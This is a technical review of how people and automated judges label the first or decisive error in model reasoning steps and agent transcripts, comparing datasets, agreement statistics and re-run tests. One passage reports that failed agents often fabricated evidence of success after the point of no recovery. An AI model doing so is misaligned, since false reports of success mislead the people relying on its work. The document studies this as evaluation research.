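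The form that annotators fill in therefore acts as a stop rule, and it may also require them to name a culprit. Mahon's terms of reference required him to look for blameworthy acts, although he thought a list of causes was enough for prevention. The annotators for Who&When likewise had to name a responsible agent for every run. Someone collecting labels can avoid some of this by keeping the step label and adding a separate field for conditions outside the run, such as a missing tool or an unclear instruction.

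Reason's worry about latent conditions also applies to that field. The same silent terminal was probably there in many runs that succeeded, so an annotator who reads one failure can only suggest that it mattered. Airlines can't rerun real flights to test such a suggestion, but a developer can run the same tasks many times with and without the change and compare the failure rates.

If annotators stop searching for the same reasons as accident investigators, many of their labels will mark a step after the first mistake. The studies of manuals and investigators do not show that annotators stop for these reasons, because annotators have different records, rules and deadlines. People collecting labels can get some evidence with little extra work by asking annotators to record why they looked no further back. Annotators might have checked the earlier steps and found no mistake, been unable to trace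 the problem further, or run out of time. The labels to give to a second annotator first are those where the search ended for either of the last two reasons.

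## What step-by-step labels of written reasoning show

People who label the written reasoning of language models usually read a solution from the top, judge each step, and stop at the first wrong one, whereas accident investigators work backwards from a crash and have to decide where to stop. Researchers have collected such step labels since 2022, mostly for mathematics, and use them to train *process reward models*, verifiers that score every step of a solution. An annotator of agent transcripts has to find the mistakes and then choose which one to blame. The first-error rule removes that choice, so these labels show how well people find mistakes.

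### Why annotators stop at the first wrong step

When labels stop at the first error, it is usually because it is unclear how to judge the steps after it. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a solution that calculates x = 2 when x should be 3. The later steps may follow the rules of algebra but use the wrong number, so annotators could reasonably disagree about whether those steps are correct. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) ignored later errors for much the same reason.

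*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of about 800,000 step labels on competition mathematics. In the first phase, labelers spent much of their time on long, uninteresting solutions. To save time, the task in the second phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, ended at the first wrong step.

The first wrong step is not always the decisive error. In an example from Tyen and colleagues, a model has to put "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" in alphabetical order. It leaves out "hypochlorite" at step 4, and the label marks this as the mistake. But the model restores the word at step 5, and its final answer is correct.

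Solutions to hard problems often reach the right answer despite a wrong step. Zheng and colleagues had solutions with correct answers checked by experts, who found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for the hardest olympiad problems. The first wrong step in a failed solution may also have been harmless. A label marking that step would then be early if compared with the decisive error. If labels are compared with the first error instead, a label can be late only if the annotator missed that error or thought it acceptable.

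### Who labeled, and what they could see

Before PRM800K, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) collected labels of this kind at DeepMind for *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. Their annotators marked the first "major mistake", a step that was false or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. Tyen and colleagues' BIG-Bench Mistake covers simple puzzles such as sorting words and tracking objects that change hands.

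| Collection | Annotators | What they knew | How the researchers handled disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues, 2022 | 21 of 91 candidates, chosen by a test | A reference solution | Dropped annotators who often disagreed with others |
| PRM800K, 2023 | Labelers who passed a 30-question test | The final answer | Dropped labelers who did badly on control questions |
| BIG-Bench Mistake, 2023 | Non-experts | Written guidelines | Took the majority of at least three labels |
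| ProcessBench, 2024 | People with doctoral-level mathematics | A reference solution and the answer | Added annotators until three agreed, up to five |

Agreement was very high on easy material. For four of the five BIG-Bench Mistake tasks, people did the labeling, and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.979 and 0.998. Tyen and colleagues had chosen tasks where mistakes were likely to be unambiguous, so these figures are close to the best anyone could hope for. (Language models did much worse in 2023, when GPT-4 found the right step about 53% of the time. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that newer reasoning models have become able to identify such errors.)

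Uesato and colleagues' annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance, was 0.915. The figure is slightly inflated because the researchers had removed four annotators for low agreement on the same solutions.

In the same study, annotators who reviewed solutions with the right final answer agreed 87% of the time on whether the reasoning was correct throughout, but kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was only 0.34. Most of these solutions were sound, so two people who called nearly everything correct would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance. In one solution where all the calculations were correct, an annotator marked an empty line before the final answer as the mistake.

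Uesato and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer often comes with a fairly clear mistake, while a flaw behind a right answer can be subtle. Annotators may also look harder when they know the answer is wrong. The two figures come from different tasks (naming a step and answering yes or no), so they cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

Even experts often disagreed on ProcessBench's harder problems. Among the retained solutions that contained a mistake, the first three experts all named the same step in 66.7% of cases for grade-school problems and 47.8% for the hardest ones. The researchers discarded about 30% of all solutions, mainly because no three of five experts agreed. Discarding them makes the published labels more trustworthy but removes the solutions where the location of the mistake is most debatable. The agreement figures do not show whether the outvoted experts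 had marked earlier or later steps.

The annotators for ProcessBench, PRM800K and the DeepMind study knew the correct answer. The first two teams had good reasons for providing it. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues found that experts became hesitant when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so they gave them reference solutions and told them to keep checking every step. For PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues withheld reference solutions because these might bias labelers towards one route, but supplied the final answers to help labelers notice their own misunderstandings.

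But knowing the answer can also lead labelers to expect a mistake. Only 13.2% of the solutions in PRM800K's second phase ended correctly, so labelers could reasonably assume that a solution contained a mistake, which might have made them quicker to mark an odd but valid step as wrong. Zheng and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. They still let the outcome overrule the experts when the final answer was wrong but the experts had found no mistake. They discarded those solutions, which made up less than 1% of the total.

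### Newer collections

*Hard2Verify* (2025) uses recent open-ended mathematics problems, with solutions by the strongest models of the time. The human labeling took more than 500 hours. Many open-source verifiers did worse on it than the larger proprietary models. Open-ended problems often have no short final answer for annotators to check against, so labeling their solutions is more like judging an agent's report or code.

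*ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) covers tasks closer to an agent's work. It has 1,731 step labels and 485 tasks that require a model to use tools such as web search, a calculator and a stock-price service. An annotator judged each step before the model took the next one. If the step was wrong, the annotator rewrote it, and the model continued from the corrected version.

This lets annotators keep judging steps after a mistake, because each new step builds on sound reasoning. Annotators also made their first judgments without knowing how the run would end. The labeling did not stay blind, however, because the researchers and three trusted annotators later reviewed every example and corrected labels. The method also has a drawback for studying failure: once a person has repaired a step, nobody can see whether the agent would have repaired it alone or whether the mistake would have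 mattered.

Some kinds of step are much harder to judge than others. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses a model to label the steps of other models that search for information and then answer. When its researchers labeled 50 runs themselves, they agreed with the labeling model on 84% of steps. The paper, which also used a stronger model to check the labels, reports a kappa of 0.82 for answer steps, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for written thoughts. Judging a thought meant deciding whether it added useful new information, which is largely a matter of opinion, whereas people can check an answer against a source.

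Even in mathematics, the step labelled as the first mistake can depend on how a mistake is defined. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier on labels from Lean, a program that checks proofs, and counts the first unjustified step as wrong. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as a mistake only if it makes the solution invalid. During training, the number of times the verifier flagged a step before ProcessBench's reference step rose from 158 to 379. *LeanPRM* suggests that the different definitions explain most of the verifier's shortfall on ProcessBench, but does not test this. Someone who saw the two sets of labels without the definitions could easily mistake the difference for a bias towards early steps.

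### Labels estimated by finishing the solution many times

Human labels are expensive, so many researchers estimate them. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) describes the method. A program cuts a solution off after some step and has a model finish it several times. If any attempt reaches the right answer, the program counts the solution as correct up to that step. To find the first error quickly, the program tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of whichever half contains the error, and so on. For a 16-step solution with eight attempts per test, this takes about 32 attempts instead of the 128 needed to test every step.

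Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team compared these estimates with human labels in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They trained the same base model on different kinds of label and tested the resulting verifiers in two ways. On ProcessBench, a verifier had to identify the first wrong step in a solution or indicate that there was none, and the score combines its accuracy on solutions with and without errors. In the best-of-eight test, it had to pick one of eight solutions to a problem, and the score is how often the chosen answer was right.

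| Source of the labels | Training samples | ProcessBench score | Best-of-eight accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |

Human labels gave the best verifier for finding mistakes, with less than a third of the data. The order was reversed in the best-of-eight test, although the differences were small, and taking the most common of the eight answers did better than all three verifiers (66.2%). The advantage of human labels on ProcessBench also depended on difficulty. The verifier trained on sampled labels scored higher on grade-school problems (74.0 against 68.2) but much lower on the hardest ones (19.8 against 44.3).

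These scores compare verifiers rather than the labels themselves, and the verifiers learned from human and sampled labels on different solutions. The test also favours human labels somewhat, because people made ProcessBench using the same first-error rule as PRM800K. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared labels more directly, using 860,000 samples that had both sampled labels and labels from the model judge. They kept a sample only if both methods put the error in the same place, and about 40% remained. This comparison included no human labels, but it shows how often two reasonable methods can disagree about the same solution.

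*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which also labels steps by sampling, reports much closer agreement. People who inspected 450 labels of steps in writing software tests changed only 46. Because they were reviewing existing labels, though, they may have let doubtful ones stand.

### A correct step and a good chance of success

The two kinds of label differ partly because they measure different things. A human annotator is asked whether a step is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. Sampling estimates the chance that a particular model will still reach the right answer:

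*V(t) = P(right final answer | steps 1 to t, finished by that model)*

A valid step can have a low V if the problem is hard, and a wrong step can have a fairly high V if the model tends to correct the mistake. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of success after a valid first step on a very hard problem. The chance that all eight attempts fail, so that the valid step is labeled wrong, is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. If the model also has a 10% chance of success after a real mistake on an easier problem, because it occasionally corrects the mistake, that wrong step has about a 57% chance of being labeled correct. More attempts would not help distinguish the two steps, because V is the same for both.

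Whether the labels come too early or too late therefore depends on the model that finishes the solutions. A weak model fails after sound steps, which makes the labels too early, while a strong one can recover from real mistakes, which makes them too late or missing. In the word-sorting example, the model recovered after leaving out a word, so sampling could easily miss the mistake at step 4.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found this weakness in the verifiers they trained when they tested them on ProcessBench solutions with a wrong step but a right answer. The verifier trained on human labels found the wrong step 38.2% of the time on average, while one trained on Math-Shepherd, a published collection of sampled labels, found it 3.8% of the time.

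If a step counts as wrong only when every sampled attempt to continue from it fails, the first wrong step is roughly where failure becomes inevitable for that model. The formula in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* is similar, and it marks the payment in the hotel booking run rather than the planner's use of pounds. Either kind of label may miss the decisive error, since a human first-error label can mark a harmless mistake and a sampled label can mark the step where the last chance of success disappeared.

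In the same study, four published automated verifiers gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of the solutions they examined, a pattern similar to a person blaming the last visible step. The final step usually contains the answer, so these verifiers may have been judging the answer more than the reasoning. Some final steps contain the first mistake, so the figure does not show how many of these scores were wrong.

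### A judge that marks down late steps

In *LUCID*, Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026) studied how a judge's errors vary with position. They had GPT-5-mini rate 594,690 steps from PRM800K as sound or unsound and compared its ratings with the human labels.

| Part of the solution | Steps | Sound according to people | Sound according to GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 169,941 | 89.7% | 92.4% |
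| Second fifth | 134,252 | 92.3% | 88.3% |
| Third fifth | 127,571 | 92.3% | 82.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 114,709 | 91.2% | 74.1% |
| Last fifth | 48,217 | 92.1% | 59.9% |

The people accepted about nine steps in ten throughout the solutions, while the model accepted a steadily smaller share as the solutions went on. In a smaller comparison on 1,000 steps, another model, GLM-5.2, showed a weaker version of the same trend. Murugaboopathy and colleagues suggest that the model's uncertainty accumulates as the solution gets longer, that it conflates a step's soundness with its closeness to the right answer, and that late steps tend to be longer and more complex.

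The comparison uses the human labels as the reference, so it cannot show whether the model was too strict or the people too lenient. The researchers also counted PRM800K's "neutral" steps, which are valid but make no progress, as unsound. This lowers the human figures, so it cannot explain why the model's were even lower.

PRM800K's stopping rule matters more. Labeling usually ended at the first wrong step, which probably explains why the last fifth has so few steps. These steps come largely from solutions that people had accepted up to that point. If the model wrongly rejected an earlier step, it might also reject everything built on it, turning one disagreement into several.

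A judge that becomes too strict as a solution goes on can label the mistake too early if it has to name the first wrong step, because it may flag a correct step before it reaches the real mistake. For example, if the real mistake in a 20-step solution is at step 18, a judge that is already too strict at step 12 may stop there. Its labels would be too late if it instead had to name the step it trusted least.

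The researchers then told the model about its bias and had it rate 1,000 steps again. Its accuracy rose from 79.0% to 85.7%, but calling every step sound would have scored 91.6%. On a set with equal numbers of sound and unsound steps, accuracy rose only from 57.1% to 58.3%. The warning made the model more lenient without making it noticeably better at telling sound steps from unsound ones. Anyone who warns human annotators about hindsight should check for this effect, since a drop in early labels could just mean that people are marking fewer mistakes.

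### Where agent transcripts differ

An annotator can often check a step in a mathematical solution using only the problem and the earlier steps. A wrong multiplication is wrong whatever happens next. An agent, however, sees only part of the world it acts on. An annotator who stopped reading the git run at step 2 would not have known that the move had failed. The high agreement on school problems is therefore weak evidence about labels for such steps.

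Stopping at the first mistake also works badly when agents repair their mistakes, as the planner did with the wrong dates in the hotel booking run. Binary search has a similar problem, because it relies on a solution staying wrong once it has gone wrong. If an agent gets into trouble, recovers and later fails for another reason, the search could settle on the later failure.

Longer records are harder to label. Solutions in ProcessBench average between five and nine steps, while the median in *LongRCA Bench* is 145. If experts disagree about nine steps of mathematics, there is little reason to expect people to agree more closely about 145 steps of tool use. Judges trained or tested on mathematics may not transfer well either. In a test by Murugaboopathy and colleagues, GPT-5-mini judged a balanced set of actions by web-browsing agents and was right 50.8% of the time, which is close to chance.

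The methods for checking annotators should transfer to agent runs more easily than the results. Uesato and colleagues tested candidate annotators on solutions where three researchers had independently agreed on the first mistake, and Lightman and colleagues regularly mixed control questions into the labelers' normal work. Someone collecting agent labels could do the same with runs whose decisive error is already well established. The control runs should include some where the agent repairs an early mistake and some where the error message comes long after the cause, because annotators who do badly only on the first kind need different training from those who do badly only on the second.

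## What human labels of agent transcripts show

Control runs need a decisive error that people already agree on, but experts who read the same agent run often mark different steps. Several teams published labelled collections of agent runs in 2025 and 2026, and their agreement figures differ widely. In one collection, two annotators chose the same step 40% of the time, while in another, agreement on timing scored at least 0.94 out of 1. Part of the difference comes from how the teams collected and scored the labels.

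### One reader or several

Zhang and colleagues divided the 184 failed runs in Who&When equally among three experts, so only one person labelled each run at first. The experts marked each label as certain or uncertain, then discussed the uncertain ones until they all agreed, without a majority vote. Finally, each expert checked labels another had written. The three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on the work.

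The experts were uncertain about 15% to 30% of their labels, depending on the expert and the type of system, which comes to roughly 37 runs. When they voted on each other's uncertain runs, they disagreed 9% to 50% of the time, but each of these rates is based on only about a dozen runs.

The figures exclude runs where the expert felt sure. If an expert confidently marked a symptom, the only safeguard was the last round, in which a colleague reviewed the existing label.

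*Seeing the Whole Elephant* used almost the same three rounds of annotation for 220 failed runs. It also reports agreement before any discussion, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 for the responsible agent and 0.64 for the step. It is unclear how many runs these figures cover, because the annotators divided the runs among themselves and the paper does not report how many runs had more than one annotator.

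For *LongRCA Bench*, 22 master's and doctoral students in computer science submitted 1,343 labels for 1,041 runs. Most runs had one annotator, but 294 had two or three, which gives 310 pairs of independent labels.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts labeled every run in its collection, MP-Bench. The researchers hired them on the freelance site Upwork after technical interviews and trial labels. Labeling the 289 runs took about 346 hours in total. The experts judged every step as correct or incorrect, rather than choosing one step. For each incorrect step, they wrote a reason and described what the agent should have done.

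Zhao and colleagues had two of their four annotators read each of 1,184 failed runs, starting from a draft by a language model.

| Source | Runs | Annotators | Agreement before discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 | One of three experts per run, then discussion | No overall figure; 15–30% of labels uncertain |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | 220 | Three annotators, then discussion | Alpha 0.72 for the agent, 0.64 for the step |
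| In and colleagues | 289 | Three experts on every run | All three marked 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked |
| *LongRCA Bench* | 1,140 | 22 students, with two or three on 294 runs | 40.3% of pairs chose the same step |
| Zhao and colleagues | 1,184 | Two per run, starting from a model's draft | Weighted kappa of at least 0.94 for the three points in time |

### What the agreement figures measure

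The plain share of matching labels is the easiest figure to read. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance matches:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters a lot when annotators choose among a few categories, but little when they choose a step in a long transcript. Two people who picked steps at random from a 145-step run would match less than 1% of the time, so kappa for a run that long would be close to the raw agreement rate.

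A *weighted* kappa gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha has a similar form, and it can handle more than two annotators and runs that some of them skipped:

*α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance*

When researchers measure agreement between annotators, they can treat steps 10 and 11 as being as different as steps 10 and 90, or make the penalty for disagreement grow with distance. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports an agreement score of 0.64 but doesn't specify which method the researchers used. If the penalty grew with distance, the annotators may have picked the same step much less often than 0.64 suggests.

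Suppose one annotator marks steps 5, 20, 35 and 50 in four runs, and another marks steps 7, 22, 37 and 52. They never choose the same step, so ordinary kappa is 0. Weighted kappa is about 0.90 if the penalty is proportional to the distance between the two labels, and 0.99 if it is proportional to the square of that distance. None of these scores shows that the second annotator always marks a step two later than the first.

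The 0.94 that Zhao and colleagues report is a weighted kappa, so it cannot be set beside the 40.3% in *LongRCA Bench* as if one team's annotators were more than twice as reliable. (Across all the main labels, including the type of error, kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94.)

### Different accounts of the same run

The 310 pairs in *LongRCA Bench* show how far apart annotators' labels are. The annotators also named a responsible role, such as the planner or the agent that checks the work.

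| | Pairs | Same step | Within five steps | More than 20 steps apart | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 310 | 40.3% | 50.3% | 38.1% | 5 steps |
| Same role blamed | 205 | 59.0% | 67.3% | 24.4% | 0 steps |
| Different roles blamed | 105 | 3.8% | 17.1% | 64.8% | 42 steps |

Of the 185 annotator pairs that chose different steps, only 31 chose steps within five of each other. The other 154 probably disagreed about why the run failed, since disagreement over which of two neighbouring steps to mark would have produced smaller gaps.

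When two annotators chose the same step, they also named the same role in 121 of 125 cases. That agreement is to be expected, so the table doesn't show that annotators decide whom to blame before looking for a step. Even when two annotators blamed the same role, they chose different steps 41% of the time.

If each run has one right answer, two annotators who disagree can't both be right. At least 185 of the 620 labels in these pairs, or about 30%, must then be wrong. When two labels are more than 20 steps apart, at least one of them is more than ten steps from the right answer. The true error rate could be higher, since annotators who agree may have made the same mistake. For example, two people who both marked step 23 in the git run would count as a perfect match.

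These figures describe the annotators' first labels, not the published ones. Two experts settled the disagreements, and the team dropped 60 of 1,200 runs, some because the cause remained ambiguous.

In a practice round on 100 other runs, the same group of students had matched in only 24.7% of pairs, with a median gap of 17.5 steps. Before the main round, the researchers improved how annotators searched long transcripts and recorded evidence, but did not change the definition of the failure point. The increase in agreement suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from failing to find the relevant steps, although the runs were different and the students had more practice by then.

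Some transcripts may not contain enough information to show where the agent went wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* examined the 184 runs of Who&When and judged that in at least 21% of them, a developer could not reliably locate the failure from the recorded outputs alone. The logs show what each agent wrote but often omit the instructions and context it had received, so a reader may be unable to tell whether an agent ignored a fact or never saw it.

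Runs also differ in how many failures annotators have to choose from. Barke and colleagues had annotators mark every failure in a run before choosing the critical one. The annotators found 295 failures in 44 runs of a general-purpose web and file system, or 6.7 per run, but only 39 in 29 retail customer-service runs, or 1.3 per run. A bias toward late failures would have little effect on the retail labels, because most of those runs contain only one failure.

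### Agreement that starts from a draft

Two people independently reviewed each run for Zhao and colleagues, but both started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6. People's judgments tend to stay close to a value they have already seen, which psychologists call *anchoring*. If each annotator keeps the draft's step 80% of the time just because it looks plausible, they will choose the same step in at least 64% of runs, whether the draft is right or wrong.

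The high agreement could have other causes. The failed runs had a median of 27 steps, far fewer than those in *LongRCA Bench*, and the weighted score counts small differences less than large ones. The drafts may also have been good. A kappa calculated after both annotators have seen the same draft can't separate these explanations, so it is weak evidence that the labels are right.

A team that uses drafts could measure the effect with little extra work by having some annotators label a sample without the draft and comparing the steps they choose with those chosen by annotators who saw it. The team could also record how often annotators changed the draft's step, and whether they moved it earlier or later. For a stricter test, it could move the proposed step in some drafts and count how many annotators noticed.

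Even the neutral summaries that helped the annotators for *LongRCA Bench* could steer a reader by leaving out the step that mattered.

### How much room there is for late labels

Half of the decisive errors that Zhao and colleagues recorded occurred by step 7. The median lock-in was around step 12, and the median first visible sign was around step 16. Zhao and colleagues conclude that visible signs typically appear about ten steps after the decisive error.

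That conclusion comes from comparing medians, and a difference between two medians is not the median difference. Five invented runs show why:

| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Step 2 | Step 3 | 1 |
| B | Step 4 | Step 10 | 6 |
| C | Step 7 | Step 15 | 8 |
| D | Step 11 | Step 12 | 1 |
| E | Step 20 | Step 21 | 1 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

In the data from Zhao and colleagues, the two medians differed by about five steps, but the median gap within a run was one step. There was no gap in 39% of runs, and the gap was longer than ten steps in 239 runs.

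A further problem with the delay before the first visible sign is that the two medians cover different sets of runs. Some runs never show a sign, so the median for the first sign (step 16) leaves them out, while the median for the decisive error (step 7) covers all 1,184 runs. If the decisive error comes unusually early or late in the runs without a sign, the comparison is misleading. Anyone with the published labels can avoid both problems by subtracting the two step numbers within each run and reporting separately how many runs had no sign.

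An error message can even appear before the decisive error. In one run, an agent had to create a shared directory, and an error message at step 1 showed that sudo was not installed. The agent wrongly concluded that it lacked permission and eventually created the directory in the wrong place. Zhao and colleagues treat the false conclusion as the decisive error. An annotator who always marked the first error message would pick a step too early in this run and 21 steps too late in the git run.

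Failed runs also contain many conspicuous mistakes after lock-in, the point of no recovery. Only 18% of the agents stopped soon afterward. In 24% of failed runs, the agent mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, and these runs went on for a median of 21 more steps. When agents fabricated evidence of success, they began at or after lock-in 84% of the time. The most common decisive error was acting on an unverified assumption (30.7%). A fabricated result is much more striking than an unchecked assumption, so an annotator who marks whatever looks worst will often choose a step after the decisive error.

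Runs in *LongRCA Bench* leave even more room for late labels. The median run has 48 steps after the reference step, and 28.4% of runs have more than 100. In the software-repair runs, the reference step comes on average a quarter of the way through. A step picked at random from those runs would be late about three times in four, so a large share of late labels would not by itself show that annotators prefer symptoms to causes.

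All of these distances depend on human labels. If annotators systematically missed the earliest causes, the true decisive errors would be even further from the end than the published figures indicate.

### Several right answers or one

Looking for one correct step is often a mistake, according to In and colleagues. Agents can reach the same goal by different routes, so an expert's label depends on which routes the expert considers reasonable. In their example, one analyst thinks the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts an attempt to solve the problem with code. Both can have good reasons for marking different steps.

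Their experts' labels seem to support this view. Of the steps that at least one of the three experts marked as wrong, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. When one expert marked a step, a second expert chosen at random had also marked it only about 48% of the time.

But missed mistakes could produce similar numbers. If all three experts agreed on what counts as a mistake, and each noticed any given mistake half the time, 43% of the marked steps would have one mark, 43% would have two, and 14% would have three. The real figures don't match these exactly, since some mistakes are easier to notice than others, but they could still arise without any difference of opinion. The experts explained only the steps they marked, so their explanations don't show why they left other steps unmarked. To find out, the researchers could show an expert a step that only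 a colleague had marked and ask whether the expert had missed it or thought it acceptable.

Unlike most annotators, the experts had to mark every incorrect action, including repeats of the same mistake. They could disagree about many minor errors and still agree on the one that caused the failure, so the 56.1% doesn't measure disagreement about the cause.

The experts' guide included the correct answer, where available, and stated whether the agents' final answer was right. It did not warn the experts against judging in hindsight. Yet when the researchers used a language model to grade other models' explanations, they told it to check that the explanations avoided "hindsight knowledge".

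To use all the labels, In and colleagues rank the steps in each run by how many experts marked them, and suggest that developers start with the steps all three marked. This ranking favours obvious mistakes. Suppose all three experts objected to the git agent staging files outside a repository at step 23, but only one noticed the unchecked move at step 2. Developers following the ranking would look at step 23 before step 2.

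The researchers then asked language models to list every error in a run and scored how well the models' rankings matched the experts', with 1 being a perfect match. On runs of a hand-built system, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random rankings. On runs of automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that models did badly on earlier tests because those tests accepted only one answer. This conclusion goes too far, because finding steps that experts consider wrong is easier than finding the step that decided the failure, and a model could do well at the first task but poorly at the second.

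A single label makes sense when someone has to act on it, such as a developer who must choose a step to restart a run from. The definition can also guarantee a single answer even when annotators disagree. *ReCast*, for example, trains on the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. The analysts who disagree about web searches and code disagree about what counts as a mistake. They might still agree on which change would have made the run succeed, and if they don't, they can test the changes they propose.

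A single label can also be good enough for comparing automatic judges. *LongRCA Bench* took the 294 runs with several labels, replaced each reference label with one annotator's original choice, picked at random, and rescored six judges, repeating this 10,000 times. The same judge came first at naming the exact step every time. When answers within five steps also counted, it still came first in 99.7% of the draws, though the full ranking stayed the same in only 72%. The test can't detect a bias that the annotators share, because every replacement label came from someone who had read the same kind of transcript and knew that the run had failed.

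Labels placed on too late a step do more harm in training. *ReCast* treats one step per failed run as the cause and all the others as non-causes. It then trains the model to distinguish the labelled step from the earlier step that the model rates as the most likely cause. This teaches the model to ignore false leads if the label is correct, but if the label is too late, the earlier step may be the real decisive error, in which case the model learns to dismiss it.

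Teams can publish a consensus label for restarting and scoring, along with every annotator's original choice and reason. Someone training a model could then leave out runs where the annotators' choices were far apart, and someone studying bias could see which labels the discussion had changed. Publishing only the consensus label discards information the team has already collected.

### Which way the errors go

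The agreement figures show that annotators often disagree, so they can't all be right. The figures don't show whether people mark the failure too late or too early, because kappa and alpha don't distinguish between these errors and the gaps in *LongRCA Bench* are absolute distances.

*LongRCA Bench* could usefully report whether its experts usually moved the students' labels earlier or later. But the experts could share the students' bias, so this would not replace a planted error or a re-run test.

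*LongRCA Bench* provides some evidence that automatic judges tend to place the error too late, from 41 runs where the error began in an instruction from one agent to another. The best judge found the labelled step in 21 of them. Nearly all its other answers were late, and at most three were early. Its average signed displacement was +24 steps. When the researchers withheld the extra instructions that the judge normally retrieves, the share of late answers rose from 40% to 60%, and the average displacement rose to +32 steps.

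Errors in this small group are likely to be late, because the reference step is always an instruction and the agent that carries it out acts afterwards, so the most natural wrong answer is a later step. The reference steps are also human labels, so if an annotator had blamed a reasonable instruction because of how the run ended, a judge that correctly chose a later step would be counted as making a late error.

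*Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports a less direct result that fits the same pattern. On runs of one multi-agent system, a judge found the labelled step 8% of the time when it lay in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. The researchers suggest that early planning errors often stay hidden until later work fails. The accuracy figures don't show which steps the judge picked when it was wrong, and for the other two systems accuracy was fairly stable across the run.

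People may not make the same errors as these judges, but a model's errors can enter human labels when the model drafts them. If the drafting model tends to choose the step where an agent carried out a bad instruction, and annotators usually accept its proposals, the finished dataset will contain late labels that two people have approved.

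## Checking a label by changing the step and running the agent again

Running the agent again can expose a labelling mistake that all the annotators share. If the marked step decided the failure, the agent should succeed much more often after someone corrects that step. This test applies the counterfactual definition of a decisive error directly, so nobody has to imagine how the corrected run would have gone.

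### Restore, replace, continue, compare

The researcher first restores everything to its state just before the marked step, including the files, databases, open programs and the messages the agent had read. If the researcher only rewrote the transcript of the git run so that the move at step 2 appeared to have worked, the terminal would still be in the wrong folder, and the agent would continue from a situation that could never have occurred.

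The researcher then replaces the marked step with a better one, lets the same agent continue alone to the end, and uses the task's usual tests to check whether it succeeded. The researcher repeats this many times from the same point.

Some of those runs would have succeeded anyway, because the agent sometimes notices its mistake later. To find out how many, the researcher restores the same point again, repeats the agent's original action, and lets it continue equally often. Only the extra successes count in favour of the label:

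*effect of the correction = success rate with the corrected step − success rate with the original step*

Restoring a run exactly is difficult because it is easy to leave something out of the saved state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, and restored each state five times. The restored copies always agreed with one another. But they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position of the random number generator, and adding it removed every difference.

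These differences never changed the final result, but the experiment used a fixed procedure instead of a model, and a model might have reacted to them. Researchers should therefore compare a restored copy with the original run, because copies can match one another and still differ from the original.

### An example with three suspects

Suppose an agent has to report a company's sales for 2025. At step 4 it opens the file for 2024 by mistake. At step 9 it notices that its total does not match the company's press release, but attributes the difference to rounding. At step 14 it tries to open its finished report under the wrong name and gets an error message. It then submits the wrong figure. Three annotators mark steps 4, 9 and 14 respectively, and a researcher tests each label with 20 continuations in each condition.

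| Step | Successes with the correction | Successes without it | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 of 20 | 3 of 20 | +60 points | +30 to +77 |
| 9 | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 | +60 points | +30 to +77 |
| 14 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | +10 points | −11 to +31 |

The intervals, calculated with Newcombe's method, show which true effects are reasonably compatible with these results. Steps 4 and 9 clearly pass, though 20 runs leave the size of their effects quite uncertain. The two extra successes at step 14 could easily be luck, but they are also compatible with an effect of 30 points, so the researcher has not shown that step 14 was harmless. Reliably detecting a real rise from 5% to 15% would take about 140 runs in each condition.

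One run after correcting a step is not enough to check a label reliably. If the true success rate after correcting step 4 is 75%, a single run has a one in four chance of failing and making a correct label look wrong.

Steps 4 and 9 both pass because correcting either one is enough. Opening the right file prevents the error, and taking the mismatch seriously gives the agent a chance to discover it. The two effects add up to 120 points, so they cannot be shares of the blame for one failure. The earliest-step rule selects step 4 if no earlier step passes, while the rule for missed checks in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* might select step 9. More runs would not settle which step to label, because the annotators disagree about how to define the step where the agent went wrong.

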